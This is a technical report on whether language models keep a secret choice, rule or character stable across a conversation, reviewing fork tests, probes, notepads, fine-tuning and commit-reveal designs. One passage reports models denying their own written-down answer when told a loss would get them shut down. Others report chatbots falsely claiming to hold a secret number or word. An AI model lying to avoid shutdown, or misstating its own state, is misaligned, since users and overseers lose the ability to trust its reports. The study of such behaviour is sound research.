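# Prompts and fine-tuning for stable internal state in language models

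## What a language model's internal state is, and how its stability is tested

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words, punctuation marks and similar units. Chatbot software builds a reply by repeatedly picking a token, adding it to the end of the text and running the network again. People who build products on these models often want a model to keep a choice it has made, a rule, a character or a judgement fixed through a conversation or across differently worded requests. They can try to do this with prompts, external memory, further training or direct changes to the network's internal numbers. Any of these may make the output steadier, but steadier output does not show that something inside the model has become stable. A guessing game illustrates how much the two can differ.

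Suppose a user asks a chatbot to think of a number between 1 and 10 and keep it secret. The chatbot replies that it has one, and when the user asks for the number a few turns later, it answers 7. This doesn't show that the chatbot had picked 7 earlier, and *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) explains why. A tester can play the game many times with all randomness switched off until the final answer, so that the words and the network's condition are the same in every game up to that point. If one game then ends in 7 and another in 3, no earlier pick can explain the difference. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a version that needs no special access. At the end of a game of twenty questions, the user asks the chatbot to name its object, then regenerates the reply to see whether a different object appears that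 fits the earlier answers just as well.

The network may still have a strong bias towards 7, but a bias that is the same in every game does not count as choosing a number in this particular game.

### What survives from one turn to the next

In this report, a language model's internal state is whatever in its computation holds a choice, belief, rule or character and shapes later output. The text in context, the activations and the weights can each hold this state.

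The context is all the text the model reads before producing its next token. It includes every earlier turn and the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions, comes before the conversation and is usually hidden from the user. The network keeps no memory of the last exchange. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for developers, describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless", and DeepSeek's *Multi-round Conversation* instructs developers to send the whole history with each request. OpenAI can also store a conversation on its own servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it, but the earlier turns still go in as input, and OpenAI bills for them. The context window is the maximum number of tokens one request can use. When a long session reaches that limit, software has to cut or summarise the older turns, and the summary may omit a rule stated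 at the start.

Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes text. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current models, each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Layers also use what they computed for earlier tokens, so an inference made during the first turn can affect the thirtieth. Providers often cache these numbers to save time, but recomputing them from the same text with the same weights would give the same activations. Activations can therefore carry a leaning or a conclusion that follows from the text, but not a random choice that doesn't appear in the text.

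The weights are the network's learned parameters. They stay fixed during use and are the same in every conversation, so they can store facts, habits and a manner of speaking, but not what happened earlier in a conversation.

The number is missing because the text doesn't contain it, the activations follow from the text, and the weights are the same in every game. Writing the number somewhere the model will read it again, such as a private notes file, fixes this. *Thinking Machines* (2025) distinguishes among state in the activations, state that an outside tool maintains, and state that a model writes out as text. Even the outside tool's record can influence the next reply only after software puts it, or something derived from it, into the context.

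Many models already produce a kind of private text by writing out a chain of reasoning before they reply. A number written there exists as long as the reasoning is still in context on the next turn. Services differ in whether they keep it, so the same game can have a stored number on one service and none on another. By default, OpenAI leaves out reasoning from earlier turns for models released before GPT-5.6 and includes it for the GPT-5.6 models. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude Opus models from 4.5 on and Sonnet models from 4.6 on keep it, while older ones lose it when the user's next message arrives. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, DeepSeek's models drop it unless they called a tool along the way. The developer's own code can also lose the reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, developers must send the reasoning back unaltered, and it is left out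 if they switch to a model that cannot read it.

### What a prompt can change, and what training can change

A prompt changes the context and, through it, the activations. Its influence lasts only while the prompt, or something it gave rise to, remains in context, and it competes with everything that comes afterwards. Shanahan and colleagues write that an opening prompt can sketch a character only briefly, and that the conversation that follows extends or overwrites the sketch.

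Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, changes the model's weights, so its effects persist in every later conversation without repeated instructions. It is also harder to target than prompting. Making one behaviour more likely can disrupt others, and the model may learn a cue that happened to accompany the rule in the training examples instead of the rule itself.

In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are prompts paired with the replies the developer wants, and training makes those replies more probable. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token in the example reply, averaged over tokens. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. Preference optimisation trains on pairs of replies, one better and one worse. Its common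 form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one, using a frozen copy of the original model as the reference. Either method can update all the weights or use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices that take little storage and are easy to remove.

Consistency training is fine-tuning that makes a model's outputs or activations agree across related inputs, usually with the model's own responses as targets. It needs a measure of disagreement, and a common one for outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions *P* and *Q*:

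D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1 early in a conversation, and 0.5 each later on. With the later distribution as *P*, the KL divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. With the two swapped it is about 0.37, so the order matters. Identical distributions give zero. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses KL divergence both to measure change from turn to turn and as a training penalty for moving away from the model's first answer. Such a penalty preserves the first distribution even if the model was undecided, for example if it gave each of ten numbers a probability of one tenth.

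### What ought to stay fixed, and when it should move

A model can make a choice arbitrarily, such as picking the secret word in a game, but must then keep to it. No later fact can make the choice right or wrong, so any unannounced change is a failure. A rule, unlike a choice, can legitimately be changed. A model told to answer only in French should still do so after forty turns on other subjects, and stop when the person who gave the instruction withdraws it. A character allows still more variation. The model should keep the same values and broadly the same manner with a grieving user as with someone debugging a script, but change its tone.

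Stability is harder to test for beliefs and judgements, because changing them is often correct. A model should revise its answer when a user points out an arithmetic error, but not when the user only repeats the objection more angrily. Giving way then would be sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's stated view even when it is wrong. A test that counts every revision as instability rewards models for refusing to correct their errors.

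A model can also be consistent but wrong, for example if it names Sydney as the capital of Australia however the question is phrased. Consistency training usually uses the model's own responses as targets, so it can spread a wrong answer as easily as a right one. This hardly matters for an arbitrary choice, where any answer that follows the rules of the game is correct. For a belief or judgement, an experiment has to report both agreement across inputs and accuracy against an outside standard, because one can rise while the other falls.

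Drift is movement away from an earlier choice, rule or character as a conversation goes on. Not every change is drift, because a model that draws its tokens at random can give two different answers to the same question at the same point. Testers can tell the two apart by asking the question many times at each point and comparing the spread of answers. Shkolnikov recommends looking at the scores behind the chosen token, since a random draw can produce a reply to which the model gave a low probability. Setting the temperature to zero removes this randomness by making the software always take the most likely token, but a shift from 51 to 49 per cent then looks like a complete reversal. It also isn't always possible, since Anthropic's recent models reject any temperature other than the default, and DeepSeek's models ignore the setting while reasoning is on.

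### Telling a stable state from surface compliance

Surface compliance is output that looks consistent where someone trained or tested it, even though the process that produces it is not correspondingly stable. A transcript without contradictions can't rule it out. Luo and colleagues give the example of a model that changes its secret animal from an Arctic bear to a panda partway through a game, while every answer stays true of both. Sion (2026) makes the general point in *Before the Choice* that a correct choice does not reveal the process behind it, because a deliberate comparison, a stored habit and a simple local rule can all lead to the same action.

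Fork tests examine some of this from the outside. The researcher copies a conversation at some point and asks a different question in each copy, so the questions cannot affect one another. A probe question is one asked in such a copy to find out what the model now says it has chosen, prefers or believes. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) have a scripted player talk with the model up to a chosen turn. They then list candidate secrets that fit everything said so far. In one copy they ask the model to reveal its secret, and in each of the others they ask whether the secret is one particular candidate. If the choice is stable, the model should say yes to the revealed secret and no to the rest. It can fail by confirming several candidates, by denying the revealed secret and confirming another, or by denying them all.

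Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, use a check that needs no reveal. They start the number game afresh many times, ask about a single number each time, and estimate how often the model says yes to each. If it holds exactly one number and answers honestly, the probabilities must sum to one:

P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

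If the model's yes rates for the ten numbers add up to a total well away from 1, that is evidence against a stored number. A total of 1 is only weak evidence for a stored number, because a model that says yes at random a tenth of the time, whatever the number, also produces it. Asking about all ten numbers in copies of a single game distinguishes these two cases, since a model with a stored number says yes exactly once in every game. A model that stores no number but always favours 7 would also pass this second test.

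Shkolnikov's more basic objection to fork tests is that the probe question is itself new text, so the model answers from a state that did not exist before the question. The reply is evidence of what the model favours now, and only indirectly of what it held a moment earlier. Rewording the probe question helps a little, because an answer that depends on the wording was probably not part of the earlier state. Fork tests are still good at tracking change over time, and they work on realistic material. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for drift in long coding sessions, applies the method to recorded sessions, including some in which software had compressed the older context.

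Another approach is to test the model under conditions that differ from its training. If a model was trained to keep a rule in customer-service chats, researchers can test whether it keeps the rule in a story, in another language, after fifty turns, or when a user insists that it break the rule. A failure is strong evidence that the model learned something narrower than the rule. Passing is weaker evidence that it learned the rule itself, because the tests cover only situations the researchers thought of. The insistent user also must not present real evidence, or the test will count a sensible revision as a failure.

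Placebo controls test whether the content of an intervention matters or whether any intervention at all would have helped. The placebo for a reminder is an irrelevant message of the same length in the same place. For fine-tuning, it is the same amount of training on unrelated examples. For a direction in activation space, it is a random direction, and *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a test with 22 random directions. Placebo controls don't show where in the model the effect occurs.

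Researchers examine a model's internal state with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a property, such as whether the model represents a statement as true. The probe multiplies each number in the activation vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If this works on new examples, the information is present in the activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress caution about what this implies in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The main danger is assuming that the model uses whatever a probe can detect. The probe may also have learned the task itself instead of finding structure in the model, and *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes the standard check for this, called a control task. Activations at the answer contain the answer, so *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) uses activations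 from before the answer text begins. A probe may also find nothing because it is a poor instrument, so Sion asks for positive controls, cases where the property is known to be present, before anyone concludes from a failed probe that the property is absent.

Researchers can also skip the classifier and measure how far activations move, for instance between a clean prompt and a wrapped prompt (the same request with added text that shouldn't change the answer), or between the start and end of a conversation. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. It is easy to compute but can miss important changes. Suppose a toy network's activations are (10, 1) in one case and (10, −1) in another. Their cosine similarity is 0.98, but if the sign of the second number decides between yes and no, the answer has reversed. Different wording also shifts activations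 even when nothing important has changed, so distances mean little without a baseline from harmless rewording.

Only a causal test shows that something in the activations matters to the output. In patching, a researcher copies activations from one run into another and checks whether the output changes accordingly. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations, and ablation removes one. If removing the supposed representation of a rule leaves the rule-following intact, either the model was relying on something else or the removal was incomplete. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) requires the removal to be both complete, taking out all of the property, and selective, leaving unrelated information alone. Positive results can also be ambiguous. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) points out that patching identifies which parts of the computation influence an answer, but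 not whether they hold the relevant information or merely pass along an intermediate signal. Steering shows that a direction can change the output, but a strong enough push can produce behaviour that the model would never have reached on its own. Showing that the model ordinarily represents its character or judgement along that direction takes separate evidence, ideally a probe reading that predicts behaviour without steering.

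## Keeping a secret choice through a conversation

A secret choice is the clearest example of something a model should hold fixed. In twenty questions, a human host thinks of an object and checks every question against it. Shanahan and colleagues argued that a chatbot playing host does not have to choose an object. It can make up each answer as it goes, as long as at least one object fits all its answers so far. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits.

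They also thought the shortcoming was easy to fix. The chatbot could write down a specific object in a monologue hidden from the player, or put it in the visible conversation in encoded form. Researchers have since measured how badly models do without such a record, and have tried fine-tuning them to keep the choice stable without writing it down.

### What the visible conversation cannot hold

Baldelli and colleagues turned the argument into a theorem about what they call private state interactive tasks. In such a task, the host privately picks a secret from a set of possible secrets. A fixed rule then determines the correct reply to every message, given the secret and the conversation so far. In Hangman the secret is a word, and the rule gives the positions of each guessed letter. The theorem concerns public-only chat agents, which are models whose replies depend on the visible conversation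 and nothing else. If H is the conversation before turn t, x is the player's new message and y is the reply, then

y_t ~ π(· | H_{t−1}, x_t)

where π is a probability distribution over replies. Private notes and retained reasoning do not appear in the formula, so an agent of this kind has neither.

An agent is consistent if there is one secret for which all its replies are correct. It preserves secrecy if at least one other secret still fits the conversation at every point before the rules of the game single out the answer. According to the theorem, no public-only agent can guarantee both.

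A small Hangman game shows how the proof works. Suppose the board reads "_ a _ e", "cake" and "lane" both fit the earlier answers, and the player guesses K. A host who chose "cake" must say yes and fill in the third letter, while a host who chose "lane" must say no. The visible conversation is the same in both cases, so a public-only model says yes with the same probability p in both, but p would have to be 1 for "cake" and 0 for "lane". Answering at random with p = 0.5 would be wrong half the time for either word. The same reasoning applies to any two surviving secrets and any question that separates them. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that the model could tell the two cases apart only if the conversation contained information about the word, which would give the secret away.

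### A model that always picks the same word

The proof assumes that the host could have chosen either word. But a model could have weights that lead it to "planet" whenever a user opens a game of Hangman with a particular message, and it could work the word out again on every turn. All its replies would be correct for "planet", and for most of the game other words would fit too. This model would be both consistent and secret by the definitions above, although it reads only the visible conversation. The theorem is therefore too strong if taken literally. The proof concludes only that consistency must fail "for some secret". It shows that a model restricted to the visible text cannot keep a choice that varies between games with identical transcripts.

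This workaround makes the word predictable. Anyone who has played one game knows the answer to the next, so the word is only nominally secret. The model could do a little better by deriving the word from details of the user's opening message, so that different openings led to different words, but a player could still replay an opening and learn the answer. Shanahan and colleagues' encoded record is another way around the theorem. It makes the transcripts differ from game to game, so the word can vary and stay secret from any player who cannot break the code.

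Real models have strong favourites. In Baldelli and colleagues' games, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, strongly favoured "planet", and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B strongly favoured "python". When asked to choose an illness, two of the four models tested picked sarcoidosis, a rare inflammatory disease, more often than any other.

A model that favours one number can appear to have stored a choice when it hasn't. Huang and colleagues asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to think of a number from 1 to 10. At a low temperature, it said yes to 7 in 89.5 per cent of trials, to 6 in 8.5 per cent and to 8 in 0.5 per cent. Those rates add up to 0.985, very close to the total of 1 that a stored number would produce. But at the default temperature, the total was 2.18 for numbers from 1 to 3 and 0.08 for numbers from 1 to 20. The near-perfect total for ten numbers reflects a bias towards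 7 and a range that happened to bring the total close to 1. Most other models failed more clearly. Eleven of the 17 models tested had totals below 0.05, which means that they denied almost every number they could have chosen.

### Hangman and the patient, with and without a record

Baldelli and colleagues applied their fork test to two sizes each of GPT-OSS and Qwen3, an open-weight family from Alibaba. In one task the model hosted a game of Hangman, and in the other it played a patient with a hidden illness while a scripted trainee doctor asked about symptoms. The fork came after four turns, with five candidates that included the revealed secret. A game counted as a failure if the model had already disclosed the secret. The researchers ran 50 games for each combination of model, task and method.

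| Percentage of games passed | Hangman: GPT-OSS 20B | 120B | Qwen3 32B | 235B | Patient: GPT-OSS 20B | 120B | Qwen3 32B | 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| Four retrieval memories (range) | 0–6 | 6–14 | 2–6 | 2–8 | 0–4 | 2–50 | 8–20 | 6–28 |
| Retained reasoning | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 | 66 | 54 | 16 | 82 |
| Notepad, model decides when to write | 50 | 72 | 12 | 78 | 46 | 50 | 14 | 26 |
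| Notepad, updated every turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 | 70 | 96 | 18 | 56 |

The notepad rows are for the simplest kind of update, in which the model rewrites the whole page.

The researchers deleted the plain models' reasoning after each turn, so these models had no private record. Their scores therefore apply to services that discard reasoning, which some current services no longer do. GPT-OSS-20B usually denied every candidate. GPT-OSS-120B did the same when it played the patient, but in Hangman it often confirmed several words at once. It tended to name "planet" as its secret word, but this didn't prevent the error, since a model can name the same word whenever someone asks for the secret and still agree to a different word when the player suggests one.

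A retrieval memory is software that saves notes from a conversation and feeds the relevant ones back to the model. These systems barely helped in Hangman. In one game, Mem0, one such system, retrieved notes that included the player's wish to guess H and the rule that the secret must be an English word, but not the word itself, because nobody had said it. The exception in the table is GPT-OSS-120B as the patient, which passed half its games with Mem0 and a quarter without. Since Mem0 stored notes on the public conversation, the more likely explanation is that the model kept arriving at the same illness from the same symptoms. The comparison with models that have no retrieval memory therefore matters more than any single score.

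Keeping the reasoning from earlier turns worked well in Hangman. With this method, GPT-OSS-120B scored 82 per cent in the table, but between 94 and 100 per cent when the researchers repeated the test with forks after two, four, six and eight turns. The repeat included the original fork point, so with 50 games per cell, gaps of about ten points between methods may be chance. The gap between having a record and having none is far larger, as the plain model scored between 8 and 18 per cent in the same repeat.

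The patient task went less well. Qwen3-32B passed only 16 to 20 per cent of its games with a notepad updated every turn, whichever editing method it used. It did no better when it kept its full reasoning, so the notepad's format can't be the main problem. This model was very prone to naming the illness in its public replies, which counts as a failure even if the private record is perfect. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that training for helpfulness and openness overrides the instruction to keep quiet, though their experiment doesn't test that explanation.

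### How the notepad works

The notepad is a short block of text that software inserts into the model's instructions on every turn and hides from the player. It has three headings, for goals and plans, for facts, and for active notes, which all start empty. In one game, GPT-OSS-120B's notepad held the word "puzzle" between tags marking it as secret, a reminder to track the guesses, the number of lives remaining (three), and the guessed letters S, R and A.

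In the version that Baldelli and colleagues call autonomous, the model has tools for editing the notepad and decides when to use them. Its instructions include a warning that its reasoning will vanish once it replies. In the workflow version, the model can only read the notepad while playing. After every reply, the software calls the model again to update the notes. This second call includes the old notes, the conversation, the reply and the private reasoning from that turn, so if the model settled on "puzzle" while reasoning, it can copy the word into the notes before the reasoning disappears.

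With whole-page rewriting, the fixed workflow scored higher for every model on both tasks. The largest gain was for Qwen3-32B in Hangman, from 12 to 92 per cent. Baldelli and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of playing the game and choosing tools at the same time. A model that replies without saving its word loses it permanently, and the workflow makes this much less likely. The comparison doesn't isolate timing, though, because the workflow also gives note-taking a separate call with its own instructions. With tools that edit single lines, GPT-OSS-20B passed 30 per cent of Hangman games under the workflow and 34 per cent when it decided for itself. Small models seem to do best when they can rewrite the whole page.

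The notes usually took up fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of what retained reasoning required. That figure counts only the text added to the context, not the extra call on each turn, so a workflow may still be slower or more expensive in a short game.

Retained reasoning and the notepad are the only methods in the table that give the model a choice to return to. Both keep the state in the context as text that a developer can read. The same idea works for rules that the user is allowed to see, with no need to hide the text. Replacing "puzzle" just before the fork with another word that fits the board would test directly whether the model's answers follow the notes.

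Having the choice in the context doesn't guarantee correct answers about it. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o choose an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. Without help, the model completed 13.5 per cent of games without contradicting itself. When the researchers named the object at every step and also supplied the correct rankings, the figure rose only to 27.5 per cent. They took the improvement as confirmation that the main obstacle is holding on to an object internally. But nearly three-quarters of games still failed with the object named in the context, so much of the difficulty must come from making hundreds of comparisons consistently.

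A model may also deny a choice that it has written down. *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on twenty questions with a short list of objects, and had them write the selected object in a labelled field on every turn. The conversation was then copied, and the model was asked about a different object in each copy. With only the rules of the game in the prompt, no model denied every object. When the prompt added that the model would lose if it said "yes" to the right guess, and would be shut down if it lost, Gemini-2.5-Flash denied every object, including the one it had written down, in 26.7 per cent of games, Qwen3-235B in 42 per cent and GPT-4o in none. Telling the models that they would lose, without the threat of shutdown, had almost no effect.

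Marioriyad and colleagues call these denials deception. However, their score counts only the yes and no answers, and the model fills in the object field again in each copy. A model that changed its object whenever the player guessed right would get the same score as one that lied by leaving "apple" in the field and denying it. Plain models in Baldelli and colleagues' experiment showed the same pattern of blanket denial, which can be explained without lying because they had no record at all.

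### Training a model to keep its answer

If fine-tuning could teach a model to stick to a choice by itself, developers might not need the notepad. Luo and colleagues tried this with a game in which the model sees ten numbers between 0 and 99, picks one, and answers yes-or-no questions from another model. They also ran a version with ten named things. Each candidate has an index from 0 to 9. After every turn, they copied the conversation, asked the model in the copy for the index of its choice, and then discarded the copy.

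Their drift rate is the number of times this answer changes divided by the number of turns. If the model names a new target three times in a ten-turn game, the drift rate is 30 per cent. They also use KL divergence to compare the probabilities of the ten indices from one turn to the next, which can detect a shift even when the most probable index stays the same.

Prompted models drifted often. In the number game, GPT-4o changed its target on 43 per cent of turns, DeepSeek-v3.1 on 38 per cent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on every turn. All three ran at temperature zero, so random sampling of their replies did not cause the drift. Drift was generally lower with named things, at 23 per cent for GPT-4o and 12 per cent for Claude. Shanahan and colleagues' account predicts some of this drift. If the model names 72 after one turn and then answers no to "is it above 50?", it has to name a different number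 next time or contradict itself. Extra reasoning did not consistently reduce drift. It raised DeepSeek's drift in the number game from 38 to 54 per cent but lowered it in the other game. Some reasoning models could not run at temperature zero, so chance may have affected their figures.

For the training experiment, Luo and colleagues used Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct and 1,009 number games that contained no visible contradictions. The loss added up two terms over the turns of each game:

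L = Σ_t [α · D(P_t ‖ P_initial) + β · L_CE]

The KL term, D, penalises the model when its probabilities for the ten indices at turn t differ from those at the first probe. The cross-entropy term, L_CE, trains the model to reproduce the probe replies in the example games. Setting α or β to zero leaves only one term.

| Qwen-2.5-14B in the number game | Drift rate (%) | Games with any drift (%) | Turn-to-turn KL | Games with a visible contradiction (%) |
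|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.8 | 100 | 3.30 | 100 |
| Cross-entropy only | 31.6 | 76.2 | 0.47 | 14.3 |
| KL only | 14.0 | 95.2 | 1.41 | 100 |
| Both | 14.5 | 95.2 | 1.46 | 95.2 |

Luo and colleagues define the metric in the last column as the share of games with no violation, which would make higher scores better. But they mark lower scores as better in their tables, and in their discussion they treat a fall in the score as a fall in violations. The heading above follows the tables and discussion. If the written definition were right, cross-entropy training would have introduced contradictions into games that had none. That seems unlikely, because it would also mean that GPT-4o contradicted itself in every game while the much smaller untrained Qwen model never did.

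On the more likely reading, the two kinds of training improved different things. The KL term cut drift by more than half, but every game still contained a contradiction. Cross-entropy removed most of the contradictions but barely changed the drift rate. Using both gave almost the same result as KL alone, so the combination did not provide both benefits.

The training targets may explain this. Luo and colleagues selected the example games for consistent answers, not for a steady target. Since nearly all their prompted models changed target at some point, many of the probe replies that Qwen learned to imitate through cross-entropy probably changed too. Those replies would still have tended to fit the answers already given, and learning to name a fitting number may have helped Qwen answer the player coherently. The KL term pulls the model back to its first reply even when its later answers have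 ruled that number out.

Cross-entropy produced the smallest turn-to-turn change in the probabilities, and about a quarter of its games had no drift. Its drift rate still stayed high, perhaps because small shifts can often change the favourite when several candidates are nearly level. The sample was small, possibly as few as 21 test games per condition, since the percentages of whole games are all multiples of one twenty-first. The games also branched from shared openings, so they were not independent. A language model judged the contradictions and was told to treat ambiguous cases as possible inconsistencies. These problems could not easily explain the difference between 14 and 100 per cent, but the smaller differences deserve little weight.

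The KL-trained model had never seen its own first reply when it answered later probes, because that reply was in a discarded copy. To repeat the reply, it could learn to pick an index from the list in the opening message and ignore everything after that. As with the "planet" strategy, the pick would be predictable, and the model could regenerate it on any turn from its weights and the opening text. The pick could serve as a real commitment if the model's answers to the player followed from it. They evidently did not, since the judge found a contradiction in every game, and correct answers about one fixed number can never contradict each other.

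The model therefore seems more likely to have learned a steadier reply to the probe than to have made a stable choice that governs its play. Both loss terms act on its answer to the probe question, and the game's instructions tell the model to expect that question and how to answer it. Rewording the probe would help distinguish a learned reply from a choice, as would asking about each of the ten candidates in a separate copy of the conversation. The most useful check would be to compare each of the model's yes and no answers with the number it names.

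### Moving the secret outside the model

A language model hosting a guessing game may never contradict itself and still not have chosen a secret. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) shows this with Bulls-and-Cows, a game in which the host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, the host reports how many digits are in the right place (+) and how many are in the number but misplaced (−). If the number is 12345, the guess 12385 scores +4 and the guess 45987 scores −2. There are only 27,216 possible numbers, so a computer can list those that still fit after each answer and catch a contradiction as soon as it happens.

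A host that has no number will never contradict itself if, on each turn, it picks one at random from those that still fit and scores the guess against it. Its games follow exactly the same probability distribution as those of a host that picked a number at random before the start, and in simulations the player needed 5.92 guesses on average against either. Scoring by logical consistency, as *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025) does for its version of twenty questions, can't distinguish these hosts. If a host without a number instead always gives the answer that leaves the most possibilities open, its answers are still consistent, but the average game takes 8.37 guesses.

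Actual chatbots fall well short of this. On 26 November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games in Turkish against ChatGPT Voice, choosing every guess at random from the numbers still consistent with its answers. In every game, ChatGPT said it had picked a number, then contradicted itself between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six answers left only 73685, but when the player guessed that number, ChatGPT scored it +2 rather than as correct. Five games on one account are a small sample, but anyone can confirm each contradiction by checking the arithmetic in the public transcripts.

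Their remedy, commit-score-reveal, takes both the secret and the scoring away from the model. A server draws the number at random and stores it where the model cannot read it. The server also draws a long random string called a salt, joins it to the number and runs the result through SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a 256-bit fingerprint. The player receives the fingerprint before the first guess. The salt prevents the player from finding the secret by fingerprinting all 27,216 possible numbers. For each guess, the model calls a scoring tool and passes the result to the player. When the game ends, the server releases the number and the salt, and the player's app recomputes the fingerprint to check that it matches.

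The design guarantees that a fixed number exists and that the tool scores guesses against it correctly. With a notepad, the player has no such guarantee, because they never see it and have to trust whoever runs it. The model could still mishear a guess, skip the tool or misreport the score, but the player can detect this afterwards by rescoring every guess against the revealed number. For voice games, Kocakir and Ugurdag suggest reading out the first few characters of the fingerprint and showing the rest in the app. The player needs the full fingerprint because eight characters allow only about 4.3 billion combinations, so a dishonest operator could try salts until a different number produced the same eight.

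The fix also matters for honesty, because a chatbot that says "I have picked a number" when no number exists is making a false statement about itself, whether or not there is any intent to mislead. In four of the five games, ChatGPT Voice named a number when asked for it at the end, and each number contradicted at least four of its earlier answers. In the remaining game, it said it had forgotten.

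Baldelli and colleagues saw similar behaviour in November 2025, when they played Hangman in the ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude apps. All three claimed to have a word and answered the first guess as though they did. They admitted otherwise only after the tester asked whether the word was written anywhere in the conversation and invited them to confess if it wasn't. Because the question was leading, the admissions are weak evidence that the models knew whether they had a word. Gemini's case was slightly different. The summary of its reasoning showed it choosing "GALAXY" on the first turn, so its claim to have a word was true at that point. It no longer had that word on the second turn, when it rejected the letter A because the word was "JUNGLE".

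Kocakir and Ugurdag recommend that an assistant with no place to keep a secret tell the user so before the first guess and offer to guess instead. The developer knows whether the service saves the assistant's reasoning between turns and can state this in the system prompt.

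## Keeping a written record of rules and preferences

A user's rules are already in the visible conversation, unlike a secret, which has to stay out of it. Suppose a user asks for a report in bullet points, sets a word limit, cancels the bullet points, asks about something else and then returns to the report. The context contains everything the model needs, but it also still contains the original request for bullet points. The model has to keep following the word limit and stop using bullet points.

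*StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) measures both abilities. It uses scripted conversations of four to eight turns in which a user adds, changes and cancels formatting rules, such as writing in capitals or staying under 80 words. The script determines which rules apply at each turn, and short programs check the replies. Adherence is the share of current rules that a reply satisfies. Relapse is the share of cancelled rules that it still satisfies, excluding rules that ordinary replies often satisfy by accident, such as a ban on the word "very".

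They first tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, on 240 conversations with 1,438 replies. Adherence fell from 0.887 at the first turn to 0.653 at the eighth. Relapse stayed between 0.09 and 0.13, with no trend. Only 27.5 per cent of conversations had neither kind of error.

Having the model write out the current rules before each reply made every measure worse. Average adherence fell from 0.79 to 0.59, relapse rose from 0.11 to 0.16, and error-free conversations dropped to 8.8 per cent. Only 0.3 per cent of the 1,438 written records, or about four, were correct in every detail, though some of the others were probably partly right. The model therefore got nearly all of the 240 opening records wrong, even though it had just one or two rules to list and no cancellations. Across the records, it omitted rules, confused one kind with another, invented rules from the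 content of the task, and always left the list of cancelled rules empty.

### A record that software compiles

*Dead text or binding clause?* (Zhu, 2026) describes ReBIND, in which software, rather than the model, keeps a ledger of the rules. Each rule has an entry containing its text, the wording the model will see and a program that checks compliance. When the user cancels a rule, the software marks the entry as cancelled but doesn't delete it. It then builds a new prompt from the ledger, with the task and a numbered list of the rules in force. In one example, the user asks for a function that makes palindromes, requests five empty helper functions, and then cancels the one named sanitize_args. The new prompt lists the other four and doesn't mention sanitize_args.

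When the small model qwen3-8b received the original conversation instead, it often wrote the cancelled function anyway. With a few unrelated requests between the rules and the cancellation, this happened in 1.1 per cent of cases when the user had requested two helpers, 23.8 per cent with five and 40.3 per cent with eight. In one output, the model defined a cancelled function beside a comment stating that it had been removed. Reading the original request was enough to cause the error, since the scripts contained no earlier replies from the model whose pattern it could have continued.

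With the compiled prompt, the model never relapsed in 2,968 usable outputs. The cancelled rule was no longer in the context, which makes this result less surprising. The method used about 1.5 times as many tokens, and between 6.7 and 10.6 per cent of outputs could not be read as valid code. Two stronger models, qwen3-max and kimi-k2.7-code, never relapsed in about 600 outputs each, even with the original conversation, so they may not need the compiled prompt for tasks this simple.

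Removing the old text seems to matter. Varshney and Yadav inserted a list of current rules before every user message but left the conversation in place. On a new set of 300 conversations, adherence rose from 0.799 to 0.877, but relapse did not fall. When they also listed the cancelled rules, under a heading with an instruction not to follow them, relapse nearly tripled, from 0.130 to 0.380.

Zhu found that mentioning a cancelled rule can also help. A one-sentence note that the rule had been cancelled reduced relapse from 13.5 to 8.7 per cent, while relapse was 14.0 per cent with an irrelevant note of similar length. A note that gave a positive replacement for the rule reduced it to 4.7 per cent. The two experiments used different models and tasks, and Varshney and Yadav repeated their list on every turn, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results. Leaving the cancelled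 rule out of the prompt avoids the problem.

Both experiments were also easier than real use because their software got every change from the script. A real product would have to detect changes in the user's own words, such as "actually, forget the bullets", and any mistake would go into the record.

### Training a model to keep its own record

StateWise fine-tunes the model in three stages to keep the record itself. The first stage uses about 9,200 examples of three kinds. Some are single requests with checkable rules. Others show part of a conversation and ask for a record of the current and cancelled rules. The rest supply the correct record and ask for a reply that follows it. The original model generates the target replies, and software discards those that break a rule.

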